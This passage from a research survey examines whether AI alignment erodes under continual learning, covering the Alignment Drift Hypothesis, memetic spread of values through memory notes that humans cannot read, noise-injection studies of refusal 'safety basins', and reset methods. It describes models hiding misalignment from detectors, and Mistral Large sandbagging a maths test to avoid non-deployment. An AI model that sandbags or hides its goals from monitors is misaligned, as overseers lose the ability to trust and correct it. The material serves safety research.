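If elasticity is right, a model that loses its alignment ends up roughly where pretraining left it. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider a worse outcome. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment, as long as their tests are unreliable and never improve.

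The idea comes from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of heat, and random motion destroys it. An aligned model is also an unusual arrangement, so random changes to its weights or memory might destroy that too. Clymer and colleagues see a flaw in this. Developers would notice and correct most kinds of misalignment, so the model would have to drift into misalignment that passes every test, and that is an unusual arrangement as well. Drift in that direction needs a further explanation, which they build from three premises:

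1. Among the weight settings that do equally well in training, covertly misaligned ones take up far more space than aligned ones. The reasoning is that a great many goals would give a model some motive to look aligned, while few goals are aligned.
2. Paths of low training loss connect the aligned regions to the covertly misaligned ones. Without such paths, training would push the weights back whenever they began to leave.
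3. After long training, weights tend to end up in larger regions, wherever they started.

Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these premises. The argument needs all three, and methods for restoring plasticity could affect two of them. Adding noise would make the weights wander more, which might help them reach the larger regions. A reset could move the weights across a barrier that gradual training would not cross, so the lack of a low-loss path would give less protection. Both effects are inferences from the hypothesis.

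Two toy models show how drift might unfold. In the first, 10,000 agents start out aligned. Each agent has its own fixed probability of becoming misaligned at each step, either detectably or undetectably. After each step, developers replace the detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose traits they draw from the current population. The undetectably misaligned agents remain and accumulate. But the process also removes agents that drift quickly, so the average time to drift rises steadily. As a result, the aligned share falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 10 and 20. If slow drifters are rare at the start, a lot of hidden misalignment builds up before drift slows down.

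The second model has only four trainable numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and variance of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and the detector's reading, which is

min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

Training also occasionally penalises alignment slightly, to represent random nudges. The detector's reading is roughly the sum of alignment and bias, so a model with alignment of 0.8 and bias of 0.1 gets a reading of about 0.9. Each correction therefore raises both, and the detector becomes less accurate every time training uses it. Noise adds to the problem, because a higher bias prevents false alarms. Eventually the model can be half misaligned and still get a perfect reading. Alignment no longer fell to zero when Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for biasing the detector, which represents the possibility that a model has to damage useful internal representations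 to fool it. The toy model shows how this could happen but is not evidence that it does in real networks, since the loss function practically guarantees the result.

Clymer and colleagues find the empirical evidence mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken alignment, and training a model against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model not trained for harmlessness or honesty, produced mostly benign chains of thought. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like imitation of characters from the pretraining data or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals that a model had acquired by chance.

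In a small experiment, they also fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-instruct on neutral instruction-following data and tested whether it became more willing to break the law to gain power or protect itself. Its willingness changed little. In GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They call the results inconclusive.

They think the hypothesis is probably false, at least for the agents of late 2025. They think it might describe more capable systems better, but even then, drift could be too slow to matter. Developers may keep improving their tests, AI systems can help with that work, and many people keep much the same values for a decade. A reader replying to the post by Clymer and colleagues objects that if further training breaks fine-tuning, the default result should be something like the base model, which would behave badly in incoherent ways but would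 not have a misaligned goal. This objection fits well with elasticity.

### Learning on the job, reflection and spread

Values can change in ways other than random drift. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three, each with a more definite cause.

One argument against lasting values is that developers lose control over how training generalises when a model learns on the job. Before release, a company can remove training environments that reward bad behaviour, but it has less control over what a job rewards. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. It cites an agent that researchers trained to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. Tasks that last for weeks might also encourage a model to plan further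 ahead for the sake of distant outcomes. Loss of plasticity would probably weaken these effects, because they depend on the model's ability to learn.

Values could also change through value systematisation, which Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* defines as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about total welfare. In an AI, a liking for emotional connection and a habit of appearing trustworthy might merge into a desire for influence over people. Obedience and ordinary morality might merge into doing what a person would ideally have wanted, which would be much better. Such a change could affect only which aims the model pursues for their own sake and leave most of its behaviour the same, so a refusal test could easily miss it.

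A model might reflect on its values in this way for several reasons. Its goals may conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do, or human preferences may be unclear. Its developers may ask it to reflect, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. Its view of the world may also change. For example, a model that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness doesn't exist might come to value something else, or nothing. Until recently, such reflection was lost at the end of a conversation, but a continually learning model can save its conclusions.

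Ngo also gives reasons why values might last. He describes systematisation as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the preservation of existing values. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and values stored in early layers may be harder to alter. Early general AI systems might also need simplicity less than humans do, because brains are more limited in size and data. Values can also narrow. A model that seeks resources may end up seeking only money if money is the only resource in its training. Ngo suggests that this narrowing could remove a hidden bad goal if the goal rarely affects what the model does and caring about human values directly is simpler.

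The third route is spread between copies of a model that run at the same time. If they share a memory or weight updates, one copy can influence the rest. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that values concerned with long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to pass them on. In his example, a model occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI welfare and leaves notes about it in a memory that humans can't read. Later copies read the notes and add to them, until many copies share a goal that began as an occasional opinion.

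When Mallen wrote this, he considered the risk speculative and knew of no clear case. A 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, a trait that spread through public posts. The case shows a strange persona spreading, but gives little sign that Grok planned to spread it. According to the follow-up, consistent, deliberate misalignment was still quite unlikely to arise by this route in the models of the time, because they were poor at stealth and long-term planning. Selection among written memories is also probably weaker than selection in reinforcement learning, so if power-seeking values did not emerge during training, they may be unlikely to emerge from notes.

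Text memories let developers look for such changes, which is one of the essay's reasons for optimism. A monitor could read what an agent has saved to memory as well as its current reasoning. But text is also easier to copy than weights, so an agent could reproduce its personality by copying a few files. Another hope is that an agent with a good memory of its past actions can explain them better, if it is honest. The essay also lists automating safety research as a possible benefit.

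Continual learning could also speed up correction. When a model behaves badly in a new situation, developers could retrain it promptly instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. They might also give it a little character training before each day's work. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's values harder to override, but also uncertainty about whether methods that work for learning skills will work for alignment. These plans depend on plasticity. A model that had lost it would benefit less from each day's correction, while the day's other updates could still do damage.

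### Results that would refute each theory

Researchers could use the models from the language rotation to test the argument that low plasticity protects values. They would take copies after different numbers of cycles, train them all to refuse equally often, and then give each the same number of updates on harmless data. If the argument is right, the copies that learn Vietnamese worst should keep the most refusals. The argument fails if those copies lose as many refusals as the others, or more.

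Elasticity and the curvature theory predict different changes in refusals as a model trains on harmless data. Elasticity predicts that refusals will fall steeply at first and then level off near the pretrained model's rate, with a steeper fall after more pretraining. The curvature theory predicts that refusals will barely change at first and then fall at an increasing rate. Testing every few dozen updates, rather than only at the end, could show which theory is wrong. Elasticity also implies that a model whose pretraining text was full of refusals should return to refusing after being trained to comply. If it kept complying, the size of the pretraining set would not be the deciding factor.

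The Alignment Drift Hypothesis is harder to refute because it sets no timescale, so its defenders could always say that the training was too short. Its premises are easier to test. Researchers could build one aligned model and one covertly misaligned model with equal training loss, then train both for a long time on neutral data. If the hypothesis is right, aligned models should become misaligned more often than the reverse. Researchers could also search for a low-loss path between the two sets of weights, although failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

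For learning on the job, researchers could compare two copies of a model that do the same amount of training, one on data that developers have screened and the other on unscreened data from real work. If both drift equally, poor control over the data is not the main cause. If systematisation happens through saved reflection, an agent should settle conflicts between its values by an increasingly uniform rule, and deleting its notes should undo the change if the weights have stayed fixed. To test Mallen's argument, researchers could plant two harmless traits in a few of the copies that share a memory: a wish to see a certain custom adopted in the long run, and an equally frequent verbal habit with no aim behind it. If the habit spreads as far as the wish, the motive to pass a value on does not help it spread.

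## Experiments that add random noise to aligned models

Several groups have added random noise to language models' weights for reasons other than restoring plasticity, such as finding out how easily a model stops refusing requests or whether it is hiding an ability. They tested the models' behaviour right after adding the noise and did not measure plasticity, so their results are only indirect evidence about noise added to keep a model learning.

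### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew a random number from a bell curve for every weight in a chat model. Together these numbers form a direction d, which the researchers rescaled layer by layer:

d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖

Here θ_i stands for the weights of layer i, and the double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Rescaling makes the noise in each layer as long as that layer's weights. They then tested the model with weights θ + α·d̂. If α is 0.1, the noise is a tenth as long as the weights. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5, because beyond that range the models were completely broken.

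The researchers tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families, on 80 harmful requests. Near the original weights, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed about as low as it had been without noise. Further away, it rose abruptly, almost in a step. They call the flat region the safety basin. Its width and depth varied between models, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

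The experiments detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that counts gibberish as a successful attack. But a basin also appeared with a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, and Llama 2 stayed fluent until the noise was close to the limit. So at some noise levels the model still writes well but no longer refuses. Halfway to the limit in one direction, Llama 2 correctly added up a company's spending over two years, but also began to answer a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. Halfway out in the opposite direction, it refused the virus request but wrongly said that the spending question lacked information. These are single answers to two prompts, but they show how a model with added noise could pass a check of its general ability after it has stopped refusing a harmful request.

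General ability seemed to change more gradually. Peng and colleagues moved Llama 2's weights along one random direction and tested the model on multiple-choice questions about algebra, American history and foreign policy. They found no sudden drop in scores, and in algebra and foreign policy the model scored best with weights slightly different from the originals.

To put a number on the basin they propose a score called VISAGE:

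VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], taken over points where S(α) < S_max

S is the attack success rate (ASR), S_max is 100%, and α is sampled uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. Peng and colleagues averaged the score over three random directions. If four noised models have rates of 0%, 0%, 20% and 100%, the formula as written leaves out the last one and averages the margins (S_max − S) of the other three, which gives 93.3. The score therefore measures the basin's depth more than its width, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a further measure for future work. Width matters more for plasticity-restoring noise because it determines how much noise the refusals can withstand.

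VISAGE was meant to predict how well a model withstands harmful fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After training on a few harmful examples, Llama 2 fulfilled 85% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna 89%. The model with the higher score did comply less often, but only by four percentage points, and the comparison covers just two models.

The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before each conversation. The VISAGE score of an early version of Mistral-7B fell from 74 to 21 without its default prompt. Test results for a noised model under its usual prompt may therefore not hold when a customer uses a different one.

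All these experiments added noise once, but a continually learning model might receive new noise every week. Independent additions of noise accumulate like the steps of a random walk, so 100 of them move the weights as far as one addition ten times as large, unless the training in between pulls the weights back. If the basin has a steep edge, the model could pass refusal tests after each addition until one pushes it out of the basin, and its refusals would then collapse with little drift beforehand. This is an inference, since training between additions could also move or reshape the basin.

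### Larger models and the choice of test

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues found basins for general ability as well. They added noise of the same typical size to every weight and tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals. As the noise increased, each score hardly changed at first and then collapsed. For Llama and Qwen, the refusal basin was about as wide as the basin for basic language ability, and the coding basin was narrower. For Mistral, the refusal basin was much narrower.

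Chen's group attributes its disagreement with Peng's group to the choice of test. Peng's group scored general ability by the probabilities that the model gave to the answers, which change smoothly. Chen's group let the model write an answer and marked it right or wrong. A refusal count is also an all-or-nothing score. Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token, and noise lowers the probability of a refusing first token from 99% to 55%. The model still refuses every time, and it switches to complying only when a complying token becomes more probable than a refusing one. The refusal count could therefore stay flat across the basin while the probabilities drift steadily, so developers who want an early warning should probably track the probability of refusing as well as the count.

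Chen and colleagues argue that the basin involves more than this threshold effect. Within it, the models often worded or structured their responses differently, but their final answers remained correct.

They tried only a few random directions, but used a statistical test to conclude with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B and a given amount of noise, more than 90% of all directions leave the refusal score unchanged. Larger models also had wider and more distinct basins, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters showed a smooth decline and no clear basin. If the trend continues, noise that restores plasticity would be less likely to weaken refusals in large models than in small ones.

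The effect of longer training is less clear. When Chen and colleagues pretrained a 127-million-parameter model, its basin gradually widened. Springer, Goyal and colleagues had earlier studied overtrained models and found that the same noise did more damage the longer a small model had been pretrained. Chen and colleagues describe the two studies as complementary but don't explain why the results differ. Which result applies to a continually learning model determines whether an amount of noise that was safe in its first year is still safe in its fifth.

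Adding noise during training may make a network more tolerant of noise. Chen and colleagues pretrained another copy of the small model, adding fresh noise to its weights before every gradient calculation. This copy learned more slowly at first but nearly caught up. It ended with a much wider basin and lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning. A model that regularly received noise to keep it plastic might gain some of the same tolerance. But the small model had not been trained to refuse requests, and the researchers chose the noise to widen the basin, not to restore the model's ability to learn.

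### Noise in activations and hidden abilities

Noise can also go into a model's activations, the temporary numbers that it computes for each input. Shahani and colleagues (2025) did this and found that harmful outputs rose by up to 27%. Activation noise disappears after each run, while weight noise stays in the model. The two are related, though. If a layer multiplies its input x by weights W, then adding noise E to the weights gives

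(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

so weight noise also disturbs the activations, by an amount Ex that depends on the input. The activation result is a reason not to assume that refusals survive every kind of internal noise. It doesn't contradict the safety basin, because a given amount of activation noise has no simple equivalent in weight noise, and the activation noise may simply have been strong enough to take the model past the edge.

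Noise can remove unwanted behaviour too. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They added noise of many strengths to a model's weights and compared its best score with noise to its score without noise. Noise should only lower an ordinary model's score, but it might raise a sandbagging model's score if it disrupts the sandbagging before it disrupts the ability.

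Two password-locked models are the most relevant cases here because their sandbagging was trained. Researchers had fine-tuned them to act like much weaker models unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, noise raised one model's best score on school mathematics fivefold and tripled the other's score on a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. With the password, when the models were not sandbagging, noise gave almost no improvement.

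Most of the other models sandbagged because they were prompted to, and noise improved their scores on every benchmark tested. Taking the best of many noisy runs would make any model look somewhat better, but it raised ordinary models' average scores by at most 14%, while some sandbagging models improved far more, in one case tenfold.

In the most realistic case, Mistral Large was told to do as well as it could on mathematics problems, but it came across a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it scored too well. Its accuracy was 66.6% on 30 problems. Two versions with added noise got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Tice and colleagues point out that this is only one such case, and that noise might damage a harder skill before it disrupts the sandbagging.

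A trained refusal resembles a password lock in that both make a model withhold something it is able to do. Noise can weaken either one, whether or not developers want to keep it. Noise can also make an attack less effective. When Peng and colleagues tested prompts designed to defeat Llama 2's refusals, some slightly noised versions of the model resisted them much better than the original did. Those prompts had been tuned to one exact set of weights. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that noise makes models less safe. Noise tends to disrupt whichever behaviour is most fragile, and that has to be measured for each model.

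### Why a model can tolerate noise but not training

It would be a mistake to conclude from a wide basin that refusals will survive further training. As in the curvature theory, only a few directions are sensitive, and a random step mostly misses them. For a small change δ to the weights of a well-trained network, the increase in the error on an old behaviour is approximately

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian of that error. Suppose the network has one million weights, and the error has curvature 1 in 100 directions and curvature 0 in all the others. A step of length 1 along one of the curved directions costs ½, while a random step of the same length costs on average

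½ × 100/1,000,000 = 0.00005

The step along the curved direction therefore does 10,000 times as much damage as a random step of the same length, and a random step has to be 100 times as long to match it. A network like this would look very robust in a noise test but could still lose the behaviour after a short step along the curved direction.

Chen and colleagues looked for such steps in real models. For each ability, they used an optimiser to find the direction that damaged it most. Even the smallest step they tried in that direction wiped out the measured ability in every model they examined, however wide its basin.

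They then compared random directions with the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights, scaling each to the same length. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a later official version of the same model was about as harmless as a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, gave a narrower and steeper basin. When the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful, refusals collapsed almost at once while other abilities stayed intact. The effect of a training step thus depends heavily on the data, which is consistent with experiments in which even benign fine-tuning erodes refusals.

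Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to a model's average score when it runs with random noise of size σ in its weights. If this average is p before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by Δθ, the average afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. In their example for refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, σ is 0.003 and p is 0.9. The guaranteed score drops to one half once ‖Δθ‖ reaches 0.0038. Noise of that size in seven billion weights has a total length of about 250, so the guarantee covers trained steps only up to roughly 1/65,000 of the length of the noise. The first step of ordinary fine-tuning would usually exceed that. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and real fine-tuning seldom takes the worst direction,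 but the theorem gives very little reason to expect that a model which tolerates noise will tolerate training.

### The alignment direction

Some directions in weight space may be safer to move along than others, and developers could use this. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version and called the difference the alignment direction. They then measured how far they could move several models along this direction, and along a direction found by harmful fine-tuning, before the models became unsafe.

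| Model | Tolerated move along the alignment direction | Tolerated move along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful direction is nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the alignment direction, but Yang and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that orthogonal moves in general are dangerous. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, and the safety basin shows that models can tolerate random moves quite well. A better interpretation is that the orthogonal space contains some dangerous directions and a vast number of harmless ones.

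Their method, AsFT, penalises movement outside the alignment direction during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples, up to a fifth of them harmful. Averaged over the mixtures, the model gave harmful responses to 4.1% of new malicious requests, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the news task was about the same. When the data contained no harmful examples, the rate was only 2.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not help.

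For models whose base version is unavailable, Yang and colleagues used a variant that estimates harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from those alone. In a comparison across different amounts of training data, the variant cut the harmful share from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the full method cut it to 3.2%. Some of the damage probably came through directions the estimate missed, which suggests that harmful directions are hard to list.

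These experiments measured safety after a single round of fine-tuning. The news accuracy shows that the penalty still let the model learn one fairly easy task. Over hundreds of tasks, a penalty on nearly every direction might limit learning much more, which would defeat the purpose of restoring plasticity.

### Do new tasks find the sensitive directions?

Sensitive directions are so rare that training on an unrelated task might miss them. Two papers on forgetting differ on this. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) attributed forgetting to the curvature of the old task's error and the length of the weight change, and suggested treating that change as random relative to the high-curvature directions. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) linked forgetting to movement along those directions.

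Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Peng who described the safety basin) measured the overlap directly in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained networks on one task, calculated the Hessian of its error, and compared the directions of sharpest curvature with the updates for a second task. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the most sharply curved 0.06% of directions, a concentration not found with random steps. The overlap appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of film reviews.

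The researchers define an alignment factor as the damage from an actual update divided by the expected damage from a random step of the same length. "Alignment" here means the overlap of directions, not a model's values. The factor was on the order of 1,000, and they found that forgetting would have been negligible without this overlap.

Their explanation is that both tasks pass through the same weights. Training on the old task leaves weight matrices with a few strong directions and many weak ones. The new task's signals run forward through these matrices and its gradients run backward through them, and each multiplication favours the strong directions. The new gradient therefore ends up largely in the same small subspace that the old task is sensitive to. For a simplified network with L linear layers and d inputs, they derive an approximate lower bound on the alignment factor at the first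 step, which simplifies to

L · d / (2r)

Here r is an effective rank, roughly the number of strong directions that the old task leaves. With three layers, 784 inputs (the pixels of an MNIST digit) and r = 10, the bound is about 118. With a single layer, r equals d in their formula and the bound is ½, so it predicts no amplification. In their experiments, the overlap did jump when they went from one layer to two, and it was larger when the rank was lower.

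A factor of 1,000 also helps reconcile this work with a claim by Chen and colleagues, who argue that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move. If the same factor applied to a language model, training could do less damage than noise as long as it moved the weights less than about 1/32 as far (the square root of 1,000 is about 32). A short fine-tuning run might stay under that limit, but a model that keeps learning for years might exceed it.

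It is unknown whether the factor applies to refusals. Peng, Zhang and colleagues used small networks that do not produce refusals, and their theory covers only the first step in a linear network. If the factor does apply, the damage could begin sooner than the curvature theory suggests, because the image classifiers' updates overlapped with the sensitive directions from the first step.

The researchers also tried to remove the overlap. Existing methods, which project each new gradient away from directions that the old task's inputs use, reduced the alignment factor from about 1,000 to about 100. A second projection, applied to the backpropagated signals, reduced it further. On a sequence of ten image tasks, adding this projection to one existing method cut the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 8.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The researchers' measure of plasticity, average accuracy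 on each task right after learning it, fell from 89.6% to 87.9%.

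## Experiments with resets

Besides adding noise, methods for restoring plasticity usually shrink weights, reset selected units to random values, or pull the whole network back towards its starting point. Each erases some of what the network has learned, so a learned refusal lasts only if the method leaves it intact or later training rebuilds it. The experiments on these methods measured plasticity, task scores or fluency, so any effect the methods have on refusals has to be inferred from how each one works.

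### What each method erases

| Method | What it erases | What it keeps | What selects the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink-and-perturb | A share of every weight | The rest of every weight | Nothing, since it treats all weights alike |
| Continual backpropagation | All weights into and out of a few units | All other units | A low usefulness score compared with the rest of the layer |
| Self-normalized resets | All weights into and out of silent units | All other units | A silence that is unusually long for that unit |
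| Regularisation towards initial weights | What unneeded weights have learned, little by little | Weights that the current task needs | The training error, which holds needed weights in place |

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, proposed shrink-and-perturb for networks that receive their data in instalments. They trained one network on half of a set of images and then on all of it, and another on all of it from the start. With the Adam optimiser, the first classified 74.4% of new images correctly and the second 78.0%. Their remedy is to replace every weight θ, whenever new data arrives, with

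λθ + p

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number drawn from a bell curve. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes p as a scaled-down fresh initialisation, which makes the result a blend of the old network and a new one.

Shrinking alone does little damage. In a simple network without bias terms, halving the weights of three layers cuts the final scores to an eighth, but the highest score stays the highest, so the network gives the same answer with less confidence. In a network with bias terms, accuracy suffered only when λ fell below 0.6. A refusal might survive shrinking for the same reason, but the noise could overturn it more easily because the margin would be smaller.

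Continual backpropagation resets only a few units at a time. Dohare and colleagues give each unit a utility score u and update it at every training step:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer hardly uses it. The algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect at first. New units are exempt for a while because they start with a score of zero and would otherwise be reset again immediately. Resets are rare. At the rate that worked best when the researchers kept adding image classes, one unit in a layer of 512 was reset about every 200 updates. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version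 that also adjusts the biases of the next layer to compensate for the old unit's average contribution.

These precautions protect the units that the model uses on its current data. Suppose one unit responds only to requests for bomb-making instructions, and the model is now training on tax questions. After 500 updates without such a request, the unit's score is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its old value, or less than 1%, which makes it a likely candidate for a reset. Adjusting the biases would not help, because the unit contributes nothing to answers about tax. Real refusals probably depend on many units that also have other functions, which might protect them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

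*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) compares each unit with its own past instead of with its neighbours. The method records how many examples usually pass between a unit's activations. It resets the unit when, judging by this record, the probability of an inactive stretch as long as the current one falls below a small threshold. If the threshold is 1% and activations come at random, a unit that normally responds to one example in ten is reset after about 45 examples without activation, and a unit that responds to one in a thousand after about 4,600. The method preserved plasticity better than the methods it was compared with on image tasks and on a language task made from Shakespeare's text. It would also be less likely to reset a refusal unit, provided that harmful requests still appear occasionally. If they stop altogether, the unit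 would still be reset, but later.

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, avoid having to choose units at all. They add a penalty to the training error L:

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the network's initial random weights and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that the current task needs stays roughly where it is, because moving it would raise the error. A weight that the task doesn't need drifts back to its initial value. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, plain gradient descent closes 0.02% of the gap at each step, so an unneeded weight loses half of what it has learned in about 3,500 steps. Across five image problems this kept networks plastic more consistently than the other methods tested, which included shrink-and-perturb and continual backpropagation.

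The choice of θ₀ determines what the penalty preserves. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method against forgetting, uses a similar penalty but pulls the weights towards their values at the end of each earlier task. Kumar and colleagues describe their method as a way of remembering how to learn. If θ₀ were the weights of a safety-trained model, unneeded weights would drift back towards values that favour refusal. But it isn't clear that such a model would stay plastic, since the experiments pulled the weights towards random values, which are known to be good for learning.

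### Illustration: a refusal under repeated shrink-and-perturb

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses a certain request whenever an internal refusal score is above 0, and the score starts at 3. Each round of shrink-and-perturb halves the score and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, with no training between rounds. After n rounds the score follows a bell curve with mean 3/2ⁿ and variance 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/4ⁿ⁻¹.

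| Rounds | Mean score | Standard deviation | Probability that the model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.15 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1.15 | nearly 50% |

By the tenth round almost nothing is left of the original score, and the model refuses or complies more or less by chance. Halving and noise together are much worse than either alone. Halving alone would never take the score below 0, and noise alone would leave a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.16 after ten rounds, giving a 17% probability that the model complies. This is one reason not to rely on the safety basin, the range of noise that refusals tolerate, when judging shrink-and-perturb, since the basin experiments added noise to full-size weights.

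If retraining brings the score back to 3 after every round, the probability is 7% right after each reset and does not build up over successive resets. But this only works if the training data raises the score, and ordinary new data may not.

### Why agents recover from a reset

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that reinforcement learning agents can recover from far more drastic resets. The paper studied agents that learn too much from their earliest experience. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and trained on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. Almost a million steps later, it still had not recovered.

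When the researchers gave a fresh network the stored experience of an agent that had failed through overtraining, the network learned the task quickly. The fault therefore lay in the failed agent's network, not in its data. This suggested periodically resetting the last few layers to random values while keeping the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the agent trains on. For one type of agent with a small network, the researchers reset the whole network.

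Scores dropped after each reset and then recovered. The agent could already make a simulated cheetah run without trouble, and on that task it regained its old score within a few thousand steps. On harder tasks, it eventually beat its old score. Across whole sets of tasks, resets raised the average scores of three types of agent by 26%, 31% and 34%.

The replay buffer made this possible. When the researchers emptied it regularly, performance suffered badly. They suggest that the buffer works as a model of the world, so a reset agent loses its behaviour but keeps the knowledge needed to relearn it. The buffer also contains the rewards, which direct the new network towards the same objective as before.

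Refusals would return in the same way only if the stored data contained them or a reward model still scored them (experiments with replayed refusals are relevant to the first case). A recovered score also does not prove that the old behaviour has returned. The hopping and running agents scored higher after their resets because their behaviour had changed. If a language model's score covered only mathematics, it could recover fully even if the refusals did not. The model would be least reliable between the reset and the recovery, so a developer would do better to keep the old version in service until the reset model had recovered.

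### Elastic Reset

In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) used resets to limit a kind of drift in which a model gets worse at language in general as it learns to earn more reward. Reinforcement learning for language models usually has no replay buffer, so they needed another way to reset the model without losing most of its progress. They didn't measure plasticity.

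Their method keeps a running average θ̄ of the model's weights θ, starting from the initial weights θ₀. After each training step the average moves slightly towards the current model:

θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ

At a reset, the averaged weights replace the model's current weights, and the average returns to θ₀. The researchers keep the value function, the part of the algorithm that predicts how much reward to expect, and this helps the model recover.

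In the first test, a system translated French into English and then the English into German. Only the German counted during training, so the English could deteriorate. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Method | German score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| English translator left untrained | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
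| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

After the first reset, the model's German got slightly worse but recovered within 5,000 steps. Its English improved sharply and did not fall back to its earlier low.

The largest test used LLaMA-7B, which learned to write answers to technical questions that users of a website would vote for. Before this training, the model solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduced this to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset kept it at 11.0% and earned slightly more reward. So undoing some of a model's recent changes can restore an ability that training had damaged, while the model still does well at the new task. The same method might preserve refusals if θ₀ were a safety-trained model.

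How much Elastic Reset would protect refusals depends on how much of θ₀ remains in the average. After n updates, θ₀'s share of the average is ηⁿ. In the translation test, η was 0.99 and resets came 23,000 steps apart, which would leave practically nothing of θ₀ if the average was updated at every step. Yet in a test on film reviews, Elastic Reset beat a variant that never returned the average to θ₀, which would hardly be possible if the average lost θ₀ so quickly. The average may have been updated less often than the published description implies. Anyone who wanted to use the method to protect refusals would first need to find out how often it was updated.

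### Moving the reference model forward

NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning method (ProRL) resets the reference model but not the trained model's weights. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001). As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty came to dominate training and the model's updates shrank. They then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and cleared the optimiser's running averages.

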